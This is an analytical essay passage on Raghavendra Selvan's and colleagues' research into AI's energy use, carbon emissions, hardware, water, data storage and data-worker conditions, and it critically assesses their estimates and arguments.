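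Selvan next applied Carbontracker to his own field. In *Carbon Footprint of Selecting and Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Selvan, Bhagwat and colleagues (2022) measured the carbon footprint of nnU-Net, a program that sets up and trains a U-Net for whatever medical dataset it is given. By default, nnU-Net trains five times on different parts of the data, each for up to 1,000 epochs.

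They ran all 1,000 epochs on microscope images of cell nuclei. For the two sets of MRI scans, they ran 100 and 50 epochs and used Carbontracker to forecast the rest. They also compared nnU-Net's usual mixed precision, which stores some numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, with full precision. The full-precision figures are all forecasts from ten epochs.

| Dataset | Mixed precision (kWh) | Full precision (kWh) | Saving |
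|---|---|---|---|
| Cell nuclei | 30.2 | 35.1 | 14% |
| Heart | 48.9 | 65.8 | 26% |
| Brain tumours | 66.1 | 84.6 | 22% |

Mixed precision saves energy with almost no drawback, since earlier work had found no significant loss of accuracy from it. It is one of the paper's five guidelines. The others are to track and report emissions, to search for good settings more efficiently than by trying every combination, to use energy-efficient hardware, and to choose where and when to train. The study also gave a reason to use live data on the grid, since Denmark's carbon intensity was about 266 g/kWh during the experiments, compared with an official average of 193 for 2018.

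Selvan and colleagues also estimated the footprint of a whole conference, MICCAI 2021, the main meeting in the field. Of its 531 accepted papers, 143 had "segment" in the title. If each team had trained nnU-Net on one two-dimensional dataset as a baseline, together they would have emitted 2.1 tonnes of CO2e, or 6.3 tonnes counting rejected papers. Selvan and colleagues compare the larger figure to the annual footprint of 27 people in a low-income country. It is also less than the annual footprint of one average Dane, which Selvan's book puts at about 7 tonnes. The true total would be higher, because most teams train several models on several datasets, and Selvan and colleagues consider the trial and error before the final training run to be the most resource-intensive part. Even so, medical image segmentation was a small source of emissions in 2021.

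### Performance per resource unit

Researchers usually rank models by performance alone, so a large model can win by a hair at many times the cost. Selvan, Pepin and colleagues (2024), in *PePR*, proposed a score that takes the cost into account:

$$\text{PePR} = \frac{P}{1+R} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{R_\text{abs} - R_\text{min}}{R_\text{max} - R_\text{min}}$$

$P$ is performance on a scale from 0 to 1. $R_\text{abs}$ is the amount of energy, memory, time or some other resource the model uses, and $R_\text{min}$ and $R_\text{max}$ are the lowest and highest amounts among the models compared. $R$ is therefore 0 for the model that uses the least, whose score equals its performance, and 1 for the model that uses the most, whose score is half its performance.

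In the team's tests on images of skin lesions, MobileNetV2 used 10.7 Wh in training and reached a performance of 0.825, while EdgeNeXt used 50.6 Wh and reached 0.866. If these are the only two models compared, MobileNetV2 scores 0.825 and EdgeNeXt scores 0.866/2 = 0.433.

A PePR score means little without the list of models being compared, which is a weakness. In this example, EdgeNeXt would still have scored 0.433 if it had used 10.8 Wh, because when only two models are compared, the one that uses more energy always has its score halved, however small the difference. Among all the models in the study, some of which used far more energy, the same two score 0.792 and 0.722. Users who care more about performance can reduce the penalty by adding a weight to the formula, but they have to choose the weight themselves.

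The team compared 131 image classifiers, with between 1 million and 130 million adjustable weights, on three medical datasets. The models were already trained on ImageNet, and the team trained them for ten more epochs on the medical images. They called models with fewer than the median 24.6 million weights small and the rest large. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, but the small models had significantly higher PePR scores for energy.

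The first result is more informative, because if two groups perform equally well, the one that uses more energy must have a lower PePR score. Ten epochs may also be too few for some models to reach their best performance. Selvan and colleagues checked this against published results for fully trained models and found a similar pattern, but they compared PePR scores, which would favour small models even if the large ones performed somewhat better after full training. Garrab, Boughriou and Ben Sassi (2026) give some independent support in *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, where they found that greater complexity did not reliably bring a proportional gain in accuracy across six models.

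Energy may not be a hospital's best reason to choose a small model. On the lung scans, the best performer, DPN-107, scored 0.696 and used 228 Wh in training, while the much smaller MNASNet scored 0.673 and used 18.6 Wh. The difference in energy is about 93 g of CO2e at the world average, a small amount for two extra points if they help patients. Daily use would add to it, but the study measured only training. Memory is a better reason. DPN-107 needed 16.3 GB and MNASNet 2.4 GB, so many more people have a computer that can train the smaller model. Selvan and colleagues make this argument themselves, with researchers in poorer countries in mind.

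### Data frugality

Data frugality means training on the most informative part of a dataset instead of all of it. Many images in a large collection are near-duplicates or add little to what the model learns. A selection method scores each image, for example by the uncertainty of the model's predictions for it during training, and drops the least useful ones.

The evidence on ImageNet comes from two methods developed by other groups. With Dyn-Unc, published in 2024, researchers dropped 25% of ImageNet-1K without losing accuracy. With InfoMax, published in 2025, the limit was somewhere between 25% and 35%; Wilson and colleagues give different figures in different places. The two groups used different networks and did not compare their methods with each other.

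Wilson and colleagues then found that dropping a quarter of the images cut energy use per epoch by 24% to 33%, depending on the network. They dropped images at random for this test, which is fine for measuring energy but means they did not show the saving and the unchanged accuracy in the same experiment. Using a quarter fewer images should not by itself cut energy use by a third, so something else, perhaps how fast the computer loaded the images, probably contributed to the 33% saving.

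Choosing the images also uses energy. With Dyn-Unc, it can take as much computation as a full training run, so the method saves energy overall only after three or four runs on the smaller dataset. A team that trains only once would waste energy by using it, but for a shared dataset like ImageNet, the energy used to choose images would have been negligible.

The "preaching" in the paper's title refers to researchers who promote such methods as efficient without measuring the energy they save. In a sample of ten methods, Wilson and colleagues found that only one paper reported energy savings, although Carbontracker or CodeCarbon would have made this easy. The gap between claims and measurements is smaller than this suggests, because only three of the ten had given energy as a motive. Eight had cited computational efficiency, and six reported time savings. The paper does not name the ten, so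 readers can't check the count without asking for the list.

Wilson and colleagues address several objections, including the point made by supporters of scaling that more data has reliably produced better models. They reply that the gains are shrinking while the costs rise, and that well-chosen data can improve a model faster than the usual scaling trend. This is a good argument against adding data indiscriminately, but not against adding well-chosen data.

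They concede more about rare cases, which a selection method may discard even though a self-driving car needs to have learned from them. Generative models also depend on rare examples, so a subset that is good enough for classifying images may be too small for generating them. In robotics, demonstrations are expensive to record, so discarding any can be counterproductive, although some teams have recently made selection work there too. All of the paper's experiments use images, and the authors accept that the results may not carry over to the text and mixed data used to train the largest models.

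Two further objections concern how people would use the idea. Those with power could cite sustainability as a reason to keep others out of AI research. Wilson and colleagues answer that smaller datasets need less computing power, which should let more people in. Researchers could also use the savings to run more experiments, a rebound effect. Wilson and colleagues reply only that people must change their habits as well as their methods.

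## Why efficiency alone is not enough

Selvan builds tools that help AI use less energy, but since about 2023 he has argued that such tools can't make AI sustainable by themselves. He sets out this view most fully in his book *Sustainable AI*, which O'Reilly published in October 2025. He mainly argues there that people should count the resources a technology consumes even when its benefits are real. Selvan thinks AI could be indispensable in fighting climate change, but he warns that its use of electricity, water and mined materials could outweigh its benefits.

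The book separates AI for sustainability from the sustainability of AI. The first means using AI to help the planet, for example by predicting floods or controlling a building's heating. The second concerns the impact of building and running AI. According to India Education Diary's *Addressing the Rising Carbon Footprint of AI*, Selvan doesn't want to limit the use of AI, but thinks people often discuss the first subject and rarely the second. He still regards efficiency as necessary. In a 2024 University of Copenhagen press release, he compared judging AI models by accuracy alone to judging a car by its speed "without considering the amount of fuel it uses".

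*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) identifies a gap between discussions of AI's own footprint and of AI for sustainability, which is the use of AI in ways that harm the environment, intentionally or not. For example, an oil company could find new oil with a small model running on wind power. The model's own footprint would be tiny, and nobody would call the project AI for sustainability, so both discussions could miss the damage.

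### Less computation, more carbon

Selvan and three colleagues first made this case in detail in *Efficiency is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2023), which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2025. The article starts from the premise that doing fewer calculations does not always save energy, and that saving energy does not always reduce carbon emissions.

Among 423,624 image-recognition networks, those of the same size differed widely in training time and energy use. One reason for such differences is that moving data can use more energy than calculating with it. Fetching data from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one 16-bit calculation, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. A network that calculates less but fetches more can therefore use more energy. Its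 emissions also depend on where and when it runs.

The claim that efficiency alone is not enough is well supported, but it is mainly a reason to measure emissions directly. Researchers who do so, for example with Carbontracker, avoid most of the problem.

### Rebound effects

Wright and colleagues also argue that a saving at one stage of a model's life can raise emissions at another. Using a model can take up to 90% of its total computation, so more efficient training may barely reduce it. Some methods also shift computation from one stage to another. Knowledge distillation gives users a small model that takes little computation to run, but someone has to train a large model first and use it to train the small one.

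Efficiency can also lead people to use something more because each use takes fewer resources. This rebound effect cancels some of the saving or even raises total consumption. Wright and colleagues imagine a researcher who gets her model to train on one GPU instead of two, in half the time. Each run now takes a quarter of the GPU time, but if she responds by running more than four times as many experiments, she uses more GPU time in total than before.

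In his book, Selvan compares this to synthetic fertiliser. Cheap nitrogen raised harvests and reduced famine, but it also led to far higher emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. The extra fertiliser fed people, however, so by the same comparison, extra use of AI may also be worth its emissions.

Whether a more efficient AI service saves energy depends on how much its use grows. Suppose a service uses 100 kWh a day and its engineers halve the energy per query. If the number of queries then grows by 40%, the service uses 70 kWh a day, which is still a saving. Total consumption rises only if the number of queries more than doubles. Wright and colleagues show that this could happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

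In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025) use the Chinese company DeepSeek as a clear example of why efficiency alone is not enough. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million for a comparable Llama model. DeepSeek's popularity then rose by 2,800%. They also argue that its efficiency started the trend for reasoning models, which generate long working notes before they answer. An 80-token answer may need about 800 tokens of notes. Even if the energy per token falls by 90%, generating the notes and the answer uses slightly more energy than generating the answer alone did before.

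The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful that efficiency caused the growth. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Developers adopted long reasoning largely because it produced better answers, and many of DeepSeek's new users may have come from other chatbots. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) reaches Selvan's conclusion more simply, by arguing that demand for reasoning has no natural limit, so efficiency can't contain it. This argument is safer because it holds even if efficiency didn't cause the growth.

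### Hardware, water and waste

The last premise is that AI has environmental impacts beyond the electricity it uses. Making, transporting and disposing of hardware produces embodied emissions. Wright and colleagues cite estimates that these make up about 10% of emissions from datacentres and 40–80% of emissions from devices such as phones and sensors. For BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, they came to 11.2 tonnes of CO2e, or 22% of the training total. Pursuing efficiency can increase embodied emissions if companies replace working chips early to get better ones, which *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) calls a form of impact shifting.

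Datacentres also use fresh water for cooling. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate of 700,000 litres for training GPT-3. That is only a little over a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool, so the harm depends mostly on whether water is scarce locally. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* that estimates of AI's water use differ by orders of magnitude, partly because some include the water that power stations use.

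Discarded electronics can leak toxic chemicals into soil and water, and people who burn them to recover metals damage their own health. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) write that the world produced 64 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022 and that the share recycled had fallen from 24% to less than 5%. The figure of less than 5% is wrong; the United Nations report they cite puts the share at about 22% in 2022. Nobody knows how much of this waste comes from AI, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge.

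This is the strongest of the three premises despite the poor data, because better software can reduce the need for hardware but can't remove it. The premise also applies to cleaner electricity. In November 2026, countries were asked in a pledge at the COP31 climate summit to support AI but power it sustainably, according to The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026). Sustainable power would still leave the mining, much of the water use and the waste.

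### Systems thinking

Wright and colleagues propose systems thinking, which means studying how the parts of a system affect each other instead of improving each part separately. They apply it to mixed precision, one of the energy-saving methods that Selvan recommended in 2022. Mixed precision makes training faster, which may encourage more experiments. It may also reduce a model's computing needs enough for it to run on phones, which could increase demand for new phones. Measuring one training run would show the energy saving but not these effects.

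This is a useful way to find side effects, but it doesn't tell anyone how large they are. Fernandez and colleagues, who include Emma Strubell, propose something more concrete. They would apply life cycle assessment, a standard method for manufactured goods, to AI models. In simplified notation, the cost of one request is

$$C = C_\text{use} + \frac{t}{L}\,C_\text{hardware} + \frac{C_\text{experiments} + C_\text{training}}{N}$$

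where $t$ is the time the hardware spends on the request, $L$ is the hardware's lifespan, and $N$ is the number of requests the model answers in its lifetime. The formula brings in embodied emissions and failed experiments, but it can also hide a rebound effect. As $N$ grows, the cost per request falls while the total rises, so a company could report steady improvement as its emissions climbed.

### The forecast of a plateau

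Patterson and colleagues, from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, were much more optimistic in 2022. They predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone in machine learning adopted four practices: choosing efficient models, using chips designed for the work, running in efficient cloud datacentres, and picking places with clean electricity.

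Between 2017 and 2021, four practices cut the emissions from training a language model of a given quality by a factor of 747. A better model contributed a factor of 4.2, better chips 13.7, an efficient datacentre 1.4, and clean electricity about 9.

They also corrected an influential 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues that one automated search for a better model emitted 284 tonnes of CO2e. The true figure was 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient hardware and much larger test runs because Google hadn't published the details. Wright and colleagues blame this lack of transparency, which is fair, but the error also shows that outsiders' estimates can be far off.

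The evidence from Google as a whole was weaker. Machine learning used 10–15% of the company's energy in each of three sample weeks between 2019 and 2021. Patterson and colleagues took this as a sign that consumption wasn't skyrocketing. But Google's total energy use was growing, so machine learning used more energy each year even at a steady share.

At first the wider evidence was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, found no consistent rise in training emissions within each task, and emissions from translation models had fallen since 2019. The trend then rose because of the largest language models. Patterson and colleagues' figures imply that training GPT-3 took about 1.3 GWh in 2020. Training Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 21.5 GWh for the GPUs alone and emitted 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep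 Rising* concludes that efforts to cut carbon have failed to curb the impact of training.

Datacentres have followed the same pattern. Their worldwide electricity use grew by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, which Patterson and colleagues cite as reassurance. But it grew by 27% between 2022 and 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects it to reach about 945 TWh by 2030, more than double the 2024 level. A Harvard study found that the 400 largest datacentres in the United States emitted more in one year than Denmark, even before the AI boom took off, according to The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026).

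Bakhtiarifard and colleagues reply to the forecast by noting that Google's emissions in 2023 were 48% above their 2019 level. This doesn't directly refute the forecast, because Patterson and colleagues were predicting emissions from the electricity used in training across the whole field, and the decade isn't over. The more serious problem is that the industry hasn't met the forecast's condition. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that American datacentres use electricity with a carbon intensity 48% above the national average, the opposite of what the fourth practice recommends.

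Critics' forecasts also need careful reading. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues attribute the whole 945 TWh to AI, although the figure covers all datacentres. Fernandez and colleagues note that estimates of yearly growth in demand differ more than fourfold.

Like Selvan, Patterson and colleagues expected that making computing equipment would probably be a bigger climate problem than the electricity used for machine learning.

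### The arms race paper

In a paper with Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and Igel, Selvan extended the argument from the environment to who gets to build AI. They released it in 2025 as *Climate And Resource Awareness is Imperative to Achieving Sustainable AI*, with a title that mentioned the arms race only in brackets at the end. They renamed it for the ICML conference in 2026.

Climate awareness means recognising AI's environmental impact, and resource awareness means recognising that many people can't afford to take part in developing it. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues argue that pursuing either alone works against the other. If developers must use clean electricity, countries without it suffer a "double penalty", since they already lack the computers needed to develop AI. If every country builds its own datacentres, emissions rise.

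The paper uses "arms race" to mean the competition between companies and countries to build computing capacity. It explains this competition with Karl Marx's idea that a society's material base, such as its factories and labour, shapes its laws and culture, which then protect the people who control the base. For AI, the base includes chips, energy, data and money. In the paper's example, a leading country restricts chip exports in the name of security, its rival has to build an industry at great expense, and the leader stays ahead. This is a plausible account of who benefits, but it does little to test whether the security concerns are justified.

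Their proposals range from individual researchers to international bodies. Researchers would consider resource use when evaluating a model, as PePR does, and register large experiments in advance. Governments would require impact assessments for AI, and countries would recognise a "Right to Sustainable Compute". The AI industry would accept a legal limit on its total emissions.

The emissions limit follows most directly from Selvan's argument, because a rebound effect can't push emissions above a fixed cap. Yet the paper covers it in only a few sentences and doesn't discuss how high the cap should be or who would enforce it. A company that thinks it is in a race has a strong reason to refuse a cap. The claim that neglecting sustainability fuels the race is also weaker than the title suggests. States and companies compete for money and power, and efficient models could help them compete harder.

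The paper discusses AI governance but says little about the risks that many AI safety researchers worry about most. It doesn't examine whether people could lose control of advanced AI or whether a race would lead developers to neglect safety testing. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues treat both "AI-apocalypse" and utopian scenarios as hyperbole, and contrast the race with problems "actually threatening our existence, like climate change". They cite other critics for this view but don't answer the opposing arguments. Some of their proposals, such as registering large experiments and setting global standards, could still appeal to people who take those risks seriously.

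### The cost of data

Selvan's work with Sophia Wilson applies the same argument to data. Wilson and colleagues define hyper-datafication as the industrial production and accumulation of data for building AI models. It includes collecting existing data, generating synthetic data, and recording new data mainly to train AI. For Ego4D, a dataset of the last kind, 923 people filmed 3,670 hours of their lives from their own point of view.

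To estimate the energy used to store datasets, they collected records on 1 December 2025 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and obtained usable ones for 554,300 of its 570,802 datasets. They estimated that storage by Hugging Face had used about 1 GWh and storage by users over 2 TWh. The emissions from users' storage correspond to the annual carbon footprint of about 217,000 people.

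The user figure rests on a guess that people keep 10% of downloads for three months. If they kept 1% for one month, it would fall to about 70 GWh. The formula also assumes that every download is a full copy:

$$E = 60 \times 0.1 \times 0.25 \times V = 1.5\,V$$

Here $E$ is energy in kWh, $V$ is the total volume downloaded in terabytes, and 60 is the assumed number of kWh needed to store a terabyte for a year. For $E$ to reach 2 TWh, users must have downloaded about 1.3 billion terabytes. Even at a tenth of a cent per gigabyte, sending that much data would cost $1.3 billion, which is implausible for a platform that offers most of its datasets free. Many of the counted downloads were probably partial.

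The 60 kWh figure also looks high for home or office storage. It equals a constant 7 watts per terabyte, roughly what an entire 20-terabyte hard drive draws, and storing a file on a computer that is already running adds very little. The result is more likely to be a large overestimate than the lower bound Wilson and colleagues call it, and they describe their assumptions in the appendix as "indicative rather than exact". The 1 GWh figure for Hugging Face is more credible, and is less than a twentieth of the energy used to train Llama 3.1.

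The study also surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, who label data and check content for AI companies. Of these, 104 earned less than $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Seventy worked at least 40 hours a week. Sixty saw graphic content such as violence or sexual abuse every day, and workers who saw more of it did not earn more.

These workers came from a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective, and they chose whether to answer. People with bad experiences may be more likely to join a collective and answer its survey, so the percentages may not hold for Kenyan data workers in general. Fifty-one respondents said they had worked directly for OpenAI, which is surprising because the company's best-known data work in Kenya went through a contractor, Sama. Some may have misunderstood the question. The survey is still good evidence that many people do this work for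 low pay, though it can't show how common each problem is.

Wilson and colleagues recommend data frugality, backed by a corporate tax on data that would help compensate data workers. The survey is stronger evidence for compensating these workers than the storage estimates are for taxing data on environmental grounds.

### Forty phone charges

Selvan's most widely repeated number has a similar weakness. In 2023 he estimated that one ChatGPT prompt used 0.19 kWh, enough to charge a phone up to 40 times. He didn't know what hardware OpenAI used, and the University of Copenhagen included his caveat that a well-optimised system might use only enough for a single charge. In April 2024, a university press release repeated the forty charges as an average. *Samfundets AI-ambitioner har en skjult bagside* (Olifent, 2024), an article in the Danish technology outlet Version2, had already used the phrase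 as a heading.

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, less than 1/500 of Selvan's estimate. ChatGPT had changed a great deal in two years, and Fernandez and colleagues point out that companies' figures are hard to compare because the companies don't specify the workload. Even so, Selvan's caveat was probably much closer to the truth than his headline number.
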